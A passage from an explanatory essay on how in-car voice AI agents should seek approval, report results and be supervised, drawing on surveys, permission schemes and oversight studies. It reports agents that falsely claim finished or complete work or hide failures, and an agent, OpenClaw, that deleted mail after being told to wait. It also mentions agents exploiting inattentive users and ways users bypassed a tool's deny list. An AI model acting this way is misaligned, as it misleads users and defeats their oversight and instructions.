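The formula assumes that silence carries no information. This is too pessimistic for an idle passenger, who would speak up after hearing a plan they disliked, but about right for someone merging into fast traffic. The formula is too optimistic if the agent misunderstands what the driver wants at the same moments that the road is most complicated.

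A veto window, in which the assistant acts unless the driver objects, suits the message to Dana. The pause after "Telling Dana Whitlock you'll be twenty minutes late" is in effect a veto window of a few seconds. For the hotel, the assistant should keep the room if the driver says nothing. Designers should also pause the countdown on any veto window while the driver is busy, since a driver who is merging for all thirty seconds of a window has no real chance to object.

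LookOut treated silence as a refusal. In its spoken mode, an animated character asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the program estimated that the user probably wanted help, or if the user said "hmm". A driver who says "hmm" may be reacting to traffic rather than to the question.

Feng and colleagues do not include a veto level. A user in their approver role must approve consequential actions, and a user in their observer role can stop the agent only by shutting it down completely. A driver in the observer role who objected to losing the hotel would therefore also stop the message to Dana.

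### What people say they want from a car

Zepf, who works for Mercedes-Benz, and colleagues asked 126 people which of five levels of autonomy a car should have for each of 14 functions. People could choose more than one level for a function. Six experts had agreed on the levels in a workshop. At level 0 the driver does the task without help. At level 1 the system makes suggestions, at level 2 it acts after approval, at level 3 it acts unless the driver vetoes it, and at level 4 it simply acts.

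| Function | Average level |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Give traffic news | 1.77 |
| Control navigation | 1.72 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Start a phone call | 1.25 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Start driving | 1.07 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

Eleven of the 14 averages lay between 1 (suggestion) and 2 (approval). People were willing to let the car tell them about the weather unasked, but they wanted its autonomy over calls and messages kept close to the suggestion level. They gave the car slightly more freedom to overtake than to send a text.

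People tended to want the closest control over functions they rated as risky for safety, privacy or their standing with others. Messaging may have scored low because a badly timed message can be very embarrassing, even though it hurts nobody physically.

People chose the veto level 258 times, about as often as full automation (245) and about half as often as approval (534). The researchers also trained models to predict which level people chose from their ratings of a function, such as how urgent or private it was. The veto level was the hardest to predict. No model scored above 0.56 for it, and guessing would score 0.5. None of the rated qualities seems to make people want a veto window in particular.

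Preferences varied a good deal around the averages. Differences between functions explained only 20 per cent of the variation in preferred levels, and differences between people another 20 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from individual likes and dislikes about particular functions, together with noise. One driver may want the car to choose the music but never touch the phone, while another may want the reverse. A designer can use the survey to choose a cautious starting level, but drivers need to be able to change it.

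The survey deliberately set no driving context, so participants could have been imagining a parked car, a traffic jam or a motorway. This matters most for messages, because choosing level 0 and typing the text yourself is sensible in a parked car but is the most dangerous option on the road. The study was also about cars that act on their own initiative, and someone who dislikes a car sending texts unprompted may be happy for it to send one on request.

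The participants' average age was 31, and 115 of the 126 lived in Germany. They were stating preferences about functions that many had probably never seen a car perform by itself. The researchers think acceptance may grow if people find that the car saves them time. Acceptance could also fall after the car makes a mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong contact.

### Permission in advance

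A driver can also answer the agent's questions before setting off by giving it a standing permission, which authorizes a class of actions within stated limits. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, this permission distinguishes A2, where an agent needs approval for every consequential action, from A3, where it acts alone inside a "bounded authority envelope". The scheme also sets what an agent may take part in separately from how independently it may act, so limits on value can apply even to an agent that only makes proposals.

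For the agent in the car, three kinds of limit cover most cases, although each has a gap.

| Limit | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Fees of up to 10 euros each and 30 euros a month | A free cancellation that leaves the driver with nowhere to sleep |
| Recipient | Messages to Dana Whitlock's mobile number | The wrong message to the right person |
| Time | Until the end of this drive | A mistake in the first five minutes |

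A spending limit needs to cap both the individual fee and the total amount spent. If the only limit is 10 euros per fee, an agent that repeats the same mistake 20 times could spend 200 euros without breaking the rule.

The calculation suggests where to set the limit. If the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent and asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit, asking even a perfectly attentive driver is worthwhile only if the possible loss is above 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 units. Below that, the agent should just act. If a permission actually limits the loss to 10 units, acting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, more than the 8.5 from asking an attentive driver. But the limit has to cover the whole loss, and a fee is often the smallest part. Cancelling the wrong room may incur no fee but leave the user paying 200 euros for another room at midnight.

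Permissions can also specify when an agent must refuse or ask. The blog post *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users sort actions into lists to allow, deny or ask about. The driver could allow the agent to send arrival times to three named people, deny payments to strangers, and have it ask about meetings with other participants.

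The agent should stop at any action on the user's denied list without asking again, since Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. A decision made while sitting at home is probably a better guide than a yes given while busy. A driver who has changed their mind can edit the list after parking.

A list of forbidden actions is easy to get around, by accident or on purpose. Ou reports that the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, gave up such a list after people found four ways to bypass it, for example by putting a forbidden command inside a script. It is safer to list what the agent may do and require the user's approval for everything else. Ordinary software, separate from the model that runs the agent, can check an amount, a phone number or a date against that list, but not a condition like "only if Dana won't mind".

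Ou also recommends sorting actions by reversibility. This fits the examples here, though Ou counts emails as partly reversible and suggests handling them in batches.

Standing permissions work best when people set them with time to think. At home or in a parked car, answering a question takes little attention and the answer is probably better. But people have to foresee situations they haven't met. Someone who allows messages about arrival times may not have thought about the day they tell one friend they are ill and drive to see another, when such a message could reveal the lie. An expiry date limits how long such an oversight lasts, and a permission for one drive is easier to think through than a permanent one.

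After the journey, the agent can propose a rule: "You approved five arrival messages to Dana this month. Shall I send those without asking?" Some software goes further and learns from past approvals which requests to let through, but it may treat habitual approval as consent. Proposing the rule while the car is parked lets the driver decide explicitly whether to accept it.

### Losing control or answering questions in traffic

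Some people want more caution because the user loses something at each level of autonomy. Zepf and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects to scales of automation because they assume that more autonomy must mean less human control. A driver who has let an assistant manage the calendar for a year may no longer know which meetings matter. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit the user's lapse in attention to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

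The calculation also leaves out people who never delegated anything to the agent. A driver may accept a 5 per cent chance of a wrong meeting time, but the six colleagues who turn up on the wrong day had no say in that choice. *L* should include their loss, which an agent will underestimate if it learns only from its user's complaints. A standing permission has the same weakness, because a driver who authorises messages to Dana can't consent on Dana's behalf to misleading ones.

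It is also unclear who is liable when an agent causes harm. The European think tank interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which several companies build, adapt and deploy an agent and each can blame another. Its policy brief on AI agents argues that responsibility should move towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It compares this to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents* uses the same law as a case study and proposes levels of autonomy for AI agents to help assign liability.

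If liability fell on whoever controlled an action, companies would have a reason to make their assistants ask too many questions. Each "yes" would be evidence that the driver was in charge, even if the driver was looking for an exit and heard only half the question. Courts and regulators would have to consider whether the user had a fair chance to check the action, as well as whether the log contains an approval.

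The argument for more autonomy is that asking is dangerous too. If each of the cautious agent's eight questions slowed the driver's reactions for 27 seconds, as a voice command did for the Utah drivers, the driver would have slower reactions for 216 seconds, on top of the time spent answering. At 110 kilometres per hour, the car would travel 6.6 kilometres in those 216 seconds. This is an upper estimate, because the slowing fades and the Utah drivers were using 2015 voice systems. But the pedestrians and other drivers along that stretch are also third parties, and they stand to lose more than the six colleagues.

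An agent that asks about everything may also drive people back to typing on their phones. Feng and colleagues also mention that users' answers can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. That would rarely apply to someone booking a hotel at a desk, but a driver who hears cancellation terms in heavy traffic may follow them little better than a layperson follows a specialist's data.

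Ou goes further and claims that when people approve by habit, asking about each action is as insecure as not asking. This overstates the evidence, because even the testers refused some of the planted commands. Ou also reads too much into a remark by Feng and colleagues, which is about safety tests of an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky. Most questions aren't worth asking if people answer them poorly, but when the possible loss is large enough, a question can be justified even if people rarely catch the problem.

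An agent that acts too freely can cause trouble for colleagues and hotels, and one that asks questions in traffic can endanger other road users. Preparing an action and holding it until the driver parks avoids both risks, so the agent should do this by default whenever the delay does little harm. It can send the message to Dana under a standing permission, because the message is useful only if it arrives soon and a mistake would matter little.

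The hotel booking has to be settled by six o'clock. Before setting off, the driver could have allowed the agent to cancel that one booking if cancelling was free. Without that permission, the agent has to ask while the driver is on the road.

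## Spoken progress reports and summaries

The driver still has to learn what the agent did, whether it cancelled the hotel under a standing permission or after a spoken answer. The agent can report aloud at three points. It can acknowledge the request right after hearing it, report progress while working, as in "I've found the booking," and summarize the results at the end. Without an acknowledgement, the driver may repeat the request, and too many progress reports are distracting. A wrong summary does the most harm, because it can send the driver to a hotel that has given the room away.

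### What silence can mean

English speakers in conversation leave an average gap of about 239 milliseconds between turns, according to *Wait for It* (2026), a study of delays in conversations with AI agents in virtual reality. An agent that has to search a mailbox and read a hotel's website needs far longer. The same paper reports that people searching the web on a phone are fairly patient, but their tolerance drops sharply once a delay exceeds 7 to 10 seconds.

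A driver who has no screen to look at and hears nothing for half a minute can't tell whether the agent is working, is waiting for the hotel's website, has lost its network connection, or never registered the request. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) uses an older term for this, "ambiguous silence", and cites research in which users of voice systems mistook a delay for a failure. A driver who makes this mistake may repeat the request, and a badly designed agent would then text Dana twice.

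A click after the request shows only that the microphone picked something up. A spoken report such as "Checking tonight's booking at the Harbour Hotel" takes about three seconds and also implicitly confirms what the agent understood.

### The BMW study of progress reports

Kirmayr's team, half of whom work for BMW, tested whether an agent in a car should also speak while it works. They recruited 45 people through one car company's mailing lists and internal channels. Each participant read requests aloud to a voice assistant that gave scripted answers at fixed times. The shorter task was to plan a route to work with a stop at a McDonald's, which took three steps and 26 seconds. The longer task was to find a contact's address in an email, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low, which took six steps and 45 seconds.

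One version of the assistant clicked, showed "I am planning..." on a tablet, and then said nothing until its full answer, which began after 18 or 33 seconds. The other announced its planned steps and interim results every five seconds, by voice and on the tablet, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took the same total time. Participants used each version for both jobs, once with nothing else to do and once while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

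| Rating | Effect size | Average change with progress reports | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | 1.01 | +1.22 | 0.90 to 1.54 |
| User experience (weighted score) | 0.54 | +0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 0.38 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| Task load (0 to 100) | −0.26 | −4.4 | −8.54 to −0.35 |

The effect sizes express each change in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Values calculated from the published test statistics differ slightly (1.14, 0.49, 0.31 and −0.33) but show the same pattern. Progress reports made the wait feel much shorter, although its actual length was the same. They had modest effects on everything else, and the interval for trust only just excludes zero.

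The load fell with the extra messages, although the researchers had expected it to rise. It fell mainly because participants felt less frustrated. Their ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly.

The study does not show that progress reports make driving easier. The car was a fixed body with a screen in front of it. Its steering wheel did not work, so participants clicked a mouse to correct a steady sideways drift. This task raised their load ratings only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, so the task was probably much less demanding than driving in city traffic. The study also does not report how well participants kept to the lane or how quickly they reacted. Bond and colleagues, by contrast, recorded lane position and braking in their simulator.

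The silent version may also have had an unfair disadvantage because it saved all its information for one long answer, which participants said was harder to absorb. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that fillers such as "working on it" would not be enough, but they did not test a version with fillers, so their argument rests on other research. A short acknowledgement followed by a short summary might work as well as a running commentary, with far fewer words.

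### Detail at first, then less

In interviews after the tasks, participants said they wanted detailed reports from a new assistant and less detail as it proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less." They wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. Several said they would want to check emails and contacts, while one was happy for the assistant to pick a McDonald's by itself.

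The drivers disagreed about how the assistant should report when they were listening to something or had passengers. Some wanted a single summary at the end so that the voice would not keep interrupting a podcast or a conversation, while others still wanted every report. Many asked for a way to mute the assistant. These were predictions by people who had used the assistant for less than an hour. Nobody has followed drivers for months to see whether they do want less detail, or whether they notice when a familiar assistant starts making mistakes.

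The researchers expect their advice to apply to jobs of up to about a minute. Rearranging a meeting with six people can take much longer, and an agent that reported every five seconds would speak 120 times in ten minutes. For a job of that length, the agent can say when it will next report, such as "I'll tell you about the hotel by half past five", so that the driver doesn't wonder about silence before then. The agent should report by that time even if it has nothing new to say. If the phone loses its connection, the phone itself should tell the driver, because an agent running on a distant server can't.

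### What drivers remember of a spoken message

A driver has to remember a spoken summary until it is useful. In *Better Driving and Recall When In-car Information Presentation Uses Situationally-Aware Incremental Speech*, Kennington, Kousidis and colleagues (2014) tested memory for spoken calendar entries. Seventeen people drove a simulator on a straight five-lane road while a voice read out entries, each with a day, a time, an activity, a place and a person. Now and then, a green light signalled them to change lanes during an entry. In one version the voice kept talking through the lane change, and in the other it paused and resumed afterwards. Three seconds after each entry ended, the driver judged whether a statement about one of the five details was true.

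Drivers remembered significantly less when the voice did not pause. They also failed 8.3 per cent of the lane changes, compared with 5.2 per cent when it paused and 5.4 per cent when there was no voice. The difference between the two voices was only six failures and could be chance, but the researchers report that driving was significantly worse overall without the pauses. Even so, nine of the 17 drivers preferred the voice that kept talking, and only three preferred the one that paused. Because these preferences did not match how well people drove, the BMW ratings are not good evidence about driving.

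In pilot tests, drivers found the last details of an entry easier to remember than the first. Following the usual advice to put the most important thing first makes a driver more likely to hear it before traffic interrupts, but less likely to remember it. An agent can therefore open with the result and close with whatever the driver still has to do.

Five details were enough to cause mistakes after three seconds, and a report on three jobs can easily contain ten. Neither experiment varied the speed of the voice, but a rough calculation suggests that cutting words is better than talking faster. At 150 words a minute, a 50-word message takes 20 seconds, and cutting 20 words reduces that to 12. Saying all 50 words in 12 seconds would mean speaking at 250 words a minute, which few drivers have practised following.

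The agent also has to choose what to leave out. *The Influence of User Tailoring and Cognitive Load on User Performance* (Winterboer, Hu and colleagues, 2007) compared two kinds of spoken summary for people who were driving, with a hidden person playing the part of the computer. People found information more efficiently when the summary took their preferences into account than when it followed only the structure of the data, and their driving did not suffer. But tailoring can leave out details the user needs. For example, a driver who normally books the cheapest room may not hear that tonight's cheap room is non-refundable.

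### A good summary and a bad one

Suppose the agent has sent the message to Dana and moved the meeting. The hotel charges five euros for cancelling before six o'clock and the full price after that. Because cancelling isn't free, the agent has kept the room. Here is a bad way to report this:

> "All sorted. I looked up Dana in your contacts and wrote her a message. Then I went through everyone's calendars, compared a few times and moved your three o'clock to Thursday. I also found your booking, opened the hotel's website and checked the cancellation terms. Is there anything else I can help with?"

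Only the first two words are false, but most drivers would conclude that the agent had cancelled the room. The report follows the order of the work, so the one job that needs a decision comes last, and its result is missing. The report takes 21 seconds to say but omits the new time of the meeting and whether the message went out.

A better version takes 17 seconds:

> "Two of the three tasks are done. Your hotel room is still booked. Cancelling costs five euros until six, then the full price. Dana Whitlock has your message. Your colleagues have the new meeting time, Thursday at four thirty. You can say 'hotel' to settle the booking."

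The report starts with the outcome, then gives the exception and its deadline, then the two actions the driver can't fully undo. If the agent has to stop for a junction after eight seconds, the driver already knows the room is still booked. The last sentence offers more detail and repeats the one decision left. Details of how the agent found the booking belong in the written record, where the driver can look them up after parking.

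If the junction is already in sight, the agent can mention only the hotel. If all three jobs had gone as planned, "All three done, and the meeting is on Thursday at four thirty" would be enough. But this short version relies on the agent judging correctly that nothing unusual happened.

### How often agents misreport their own work

A driver who hears "all three done" cannot check the claim while on the road, whereas someone at a desk can open the calendar or look at the booking page. The driver therefore cannot tell a true report of success from a false one, or from one that leaves out a failure.

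Several research groups have measured how often agents make such claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models five file-review jobs, such as checking a payment service before its release. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once. The researchers instructed the agents to explain what their review had covered, then compared these explanations with logs of what the agents had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

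In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file completely. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, it falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59 to 96 per cent for individual models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file.

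These jobs were deliberately long and tedious because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Another AI model judged what the reports claimed. The rates should not be applied to an agent that sends one text message, but they do show that a capable agent cannot be relied on to mention its own omissions when asked.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied jobs closer to the driver's, analysing 9,876 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks and a separate set of email, calendar, payment and shopping tasks that older models had carried out. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, tested 11 voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a replacement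 card and ordered a new one, when it had only placed an order.

| Study | Task | Misleading reports |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviewing files | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Advani | Airline and retail customer service | 45–48% of failed tasks |
| Advani | Telecom customer service | 3% of failed tasks |
| Advani | Email, calendar, payments and shopping (older models) | 75.8% of failed tasks where the agent reported a status |
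| Meyer and colleagues | Bank calls by voice | At least 0.8% of all calls |

The last figure is low partly because it is a share of all calls and partly because the researchers counted only failures where the automatic grader's explanation mentioned the mismatch. The voice agents completed only 63.1 per cent of the calls, so they had many failures to report. The researchers all work for the company that runs the test platform.

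A driver needs to know something else, namely how many claims of success are false. If *f* is the share of tasks that fail and *s* is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, then, assuming it reports every real success,

share of false claims = *f* × *s* / (1 − *f* + *f* × *s*)

Agents failed 22 per cent of Advani's airline and retail tasks and claimed success in 47 per cent of those failures, so about 12 per cent of their success claims were false. At that rate, if a driver hears "done" about three separate jobs, there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one of them isn't done. The share of false claims depends heavily on how often the agent fails. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a test on similar tasks in which agents that work directly with audio succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time under realistic sound conditions. If such an agent also claimed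 success in 47 per cent of its failures, 43 per cent of its success claims would be false.

The 3 per cent in telecom is the most encouraging figure. In those tasks the simulated customer could check the state of the phone independently, which may have kept the agents from claiming too much. Advani warns that this rests on one kind of task and 15 cases. If this explanation is right, a driver is in the worst position, because someone who is driving can't check the agent's claims.

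Agents may misreport their work because, as Smyth and colleagues suggest, training often rewards a convincing report without checking the work behind it. An agent that reports an easy job done will generally have done it, but claiming to have done a tedious job takes much less effort than doing it. OpenAI has attributed false claims by one of its earlier models to this kind of reward, and responded by training the model to admit failure on impossible tasks. Its later models in the file-review test still gave misleading reports on 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

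Agents also hide failures they did not cause. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into the environments of 11 agents. An everyday equivalent is a hotel website that fails to load. All 11 agents sometimes concealed a failure or claimed to have done something they hadn't.

### Apple's news summaries

An agent can also be wrong about what other people have written. In January 2025 Apple suspended a feature that used AI to summarise news notifications on iPhones. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, some readers received a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary appeared next to the BBC's logo, as if the BBC had reported it. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature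 after series of false headlines* reports that another summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played.

These cases don't show how often the summaries were wrong, since they include only the errors that people noticed. People noticed them only because the original headlines were public and journalists knew what they had written. When the agent summarizes the driver's private mail, the sender doesn't hear the summary and the driver hasn't read the original. If the agent turns Dana's "I can't wait until four" into "Dana can wait until four", the driver will learn of the mistake only on arriving late.

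Apple said it would show AI summaries from other apps in italics. Silicon Republic reported that the news summaries would return with a warning that they might contain errors. A spoken report can't use italics, and a driver who heard the same warning after every message would soon stop listening to it. The agent can instead name its source, as in "The hotel's email says cancelling is free." If a message is short and its exact wording matters, as with a reply from Dana, reading it aloud is safer than summarising it.

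### Reports based on evidence

An agent can avoid some false claims by saying only what it has established. *Voice Agents* distinguishes between producing an instruction to another system, sending it, and finding out the result. An agent that has done only the first two can't know whether the room is cancelled.

| What the agent has established | What it can say |
|---|---|
| It has found the booking and prepared the cancellation | "I haven't cancelled the room yet." |
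| It has sent the cancellation, but the hotel hasn't answered | "I've asked the hotel to cancel. No answer yet." |
| The hotel's system shows the booking as cancelled | "The hotel has cancelled the room." |

Software should enforce this distinction, because an agent that overstates its work may also overstate its evidence. Before the agent speaks, a separate program can look up the booking and allow the word "cancelled" only if the hotel's system shows the cancellation. Having a second AI model review the agent's work is a weaker check. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, apparently because they treated confident language as evidence of success. A simple statistical program trained on word patterns scored 0.83. When it flagged one task in ten, it found 72 per cent of the false successes,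 but half of its flags were false alarms. That is accurate enough for choosing which reports to check further, but a driver should not have to hear about every flag.

If the agent writes the written record from memory, it may repeat the false claims of the spoken summary. Software should instead assemble the record from what the agent actually sent and received: the text of the message and the number it went to, the old and new times of the meeting, the people notified, and a copy of the hotel's terms with the time the agent read them. The record should also list what the agent left undone, so that the driver doesn't have to work this out from what is missing.

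Some details are better left in the written record than read aloud. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, points out that an agent can complete a task correctly and still misread the confirmation code aloud. The driver can't write the code down while driving, and will need it in writing if the hotel later claims the booking wasn't cancelled.

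## Supervising an agent without watching it

A written record lets the driver check the agent's work after parking, but by then colleagues may have accepted the wrong meeting time and another guest may have taken the room. To prevent this, the user has to supervise the agent while it works, which means noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, and stopping or correcting the agent in time.

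Suppose the agent says "Moving Friday's three o'clock" when the driver meant today's. The driver has to catch the word "Friday", realise that the agent has picked a client meeting, and say "stop" before the notices go out. If the driver notices half of such mistakes, understands 80 per cent of those, and stops half of the ones understood in time, the share stopped is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 per cent

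The figures are invented, but they show that someone who does fairly well at each part can still let four mistakes in five through.

### Watching for rare failures

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and were supposed to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They began to miss more of these jumps within the first half-hour. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for the ability to keep watch like this.

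Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person must also take over when the machine fails, usually when the job is hardest. After months of watching, they have lost some of the skill they need to do this. An alarm can help them notice a failure, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working.

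*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, the tendency to check an automatic system too rarely and so miss its failures. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks that compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. In a 1993 experiment, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

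A driver who ignores a reliable agent to watch the road has their priorities right, even though "complacency" sounds like a reproach. The agent's designer should therefore not count on the driver to notice mistakes. The driver also has less information than the people in that experiment, who could look at the gauges whenever they liked. The driver knows only what the agent, or another program, reports aloud about the agent's work.

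### Regaining an understanding

Noticing a problem is of little use if the user has lost track of the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer program. When the program failed, those who had relied on it took longer to decide. They had taken in the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the change from working on a problem to monitoring the program's solution.

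Research on automated cars has measured how long drivers take to regain control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over after the car's request or the start of the emergency. Those holding a phone or looking at another task took longer. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels 83 metres in 2.7 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

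Feng treats looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to step in and being able to control the car as separate conditions that develop at different speeds, partly because drivers take time to drive steadily after they first touch the wheel.

These times are a poor guide to a mail or payment task. A driver who takes back the wheel can see most of what matters through the windscreen. Someone who takes over a half-finished rescheduling job has to work out what has already happened, including who has heard about the new time and what they replied, which requires reading and probably takes minutes. But an agent can usually stop while its user catches up, whereas an automated car has to keep moving.

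A driver who suspects a problem can stop the agent right away and work out what happened after parking, whereas people at a desk tend to find out what is wrong before they decide what to do. This makes supervision far less demanding, because the hardest part, working out what went wrong, no longer has to happen on the road. Stopping first fails when a deadline is close, or when the agent has told only three of six colleagues about a new meeting time.

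### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real work. Its data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when the coding agent Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent.

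More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

The two increases may be a single change, because a user who has to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing and seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt a fixed share *m* of turns under manual approval and a fixed share *a* under automatic approval, however experienced they are. If sessions in both modes have about the same number of turns, then

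0.8 × *m* + 0.2 × *a* = 5 per cent

0.6 × *m* + 0.4 × *a* = 9 per cent

which gives *m* = 1 per cent and *a* = 21 per cent. The switch to automatic approval could therefore explain the whole rise, but only if people in that mode interrupt one turn in five. That would be rather active supervision. If they interrupt less often than that, experience must have changed something else too. Anthropic's main figures combine the two modes, so they don't settle the matter.

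People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's breakdown, in which 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3 per cent of turns.

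More importantly, an interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but not how many mistakes went unnoticed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have been watching less closely.

Users who grant more freedom may also be giving better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that the more a person knows about the subject, the more work the agent does per instruction.

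The monitoring explanation is still plausible for programmers at their desks. Half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds, and text appears on the screen as the agent works, so an experienced user can glance over and spot a wrong turn. A driver can't watch a screen, so this kind of supervision depends mainly on the agent's own decision to stop and ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. The reasons for those stops come from The Decoder, and the last column is a judgement about how they would work on the road.

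| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Could a driver deal with it by voice? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | With difficulty, since the driver has to remember the options |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Rarely, because someone has to look at a computer |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Often, if the question is short |
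| To get a missing password or other access | 12% | Not safely with passengers in the car |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Yes, but the driver may approve without checking |

About two thirds of these stops would be hard to settle by voice. The share is probably lower for errands such as moving a meeting, which rarely need test results. But an agent stops only when it detects a reason for doubt, so it will not ask before moving the wrong meeting if it is confident it has the right one. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

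### Supervision from a phone

Passengers and people on foot can at least look at a phone. According to Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026), people can use the ChatGPT app to review the coding agent Codex's work, approve its actions and start new tasks. In the article's example, someone starts a job on a computer at home and approves the result in a coffee shop. OpenAI says the app also shows the current state of every job on the connected computers and lets the user switch models. The phone therefore offers many of the computer's controls, but on a smaller screen and usually to someone busy with something else.

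Screen size matters most for long jobs. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes at their peak in early January 2026. An agent that took a step every 20 seconds, as in the shopping task by Zhou and colleagues, would take 135 steps in that time. A user who spent eight seconds reading each step, about as long as Yan's participants spent on each prompt, would need 18 minutes to read them all. Someone using a phone while standing in a queue will read the agent's summary instead, and agents often leave their own failures out of summaries.

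The phone also has to notify the user when to look. Anthropic says that Claude Code can send a notification when a long job finishes or when it needs a decision, and that users can ask for others, such as when the tests are done. These are sensible times to notify the user, but none of them covers an agent that is still working and doing the wrong thing. Programs that monitor for unusual activity, such as forty deletions in a minute, could send an alert without relying on the agent's judgement.

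When the agent does ask for approval, it may get no answer, and products handle this differently. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to its instructions, *Exec approvals*, it blocks a command by default if the command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach a screen to ask on. Users can change this setting so that the command runs anyway. According to an earlier copy of the instructions, OpenClaw also treats a request as denied if nobody decides before the time limit.

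Other tools wait for approval. Chat SDK's *Approvals*, a guide for programmers, describes a job that stays suspended for seconds or days until someone presses a button, even if the system restarts. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, the request expires after seven days, and the program can then pass it to someone else or reject it. A week may suit an expense claim, but it is too long to wait for approval to cancel a hotel room if free cancellation ends at six that day.

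A late answer can also be out of date. OpenClaw stores the exact command with the request and will not run it if the command has changed by the time the user approves. It also will not run the command if the approval is tied to a particular file and that file has changed. A booking agent could store the hotel, the date and the fee in the same way. If the driver approves a free cancellation at 5:50 but the agent does not reach the hotel until 6:05, when cancelling is no longer free, the approval should not count.

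### The mail deletion of February 2026

One widely reported case shows how supervising an agent from a phone can fail. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a second inbox and told it not to act until she said so, but it began clearing out the inbox anyway.

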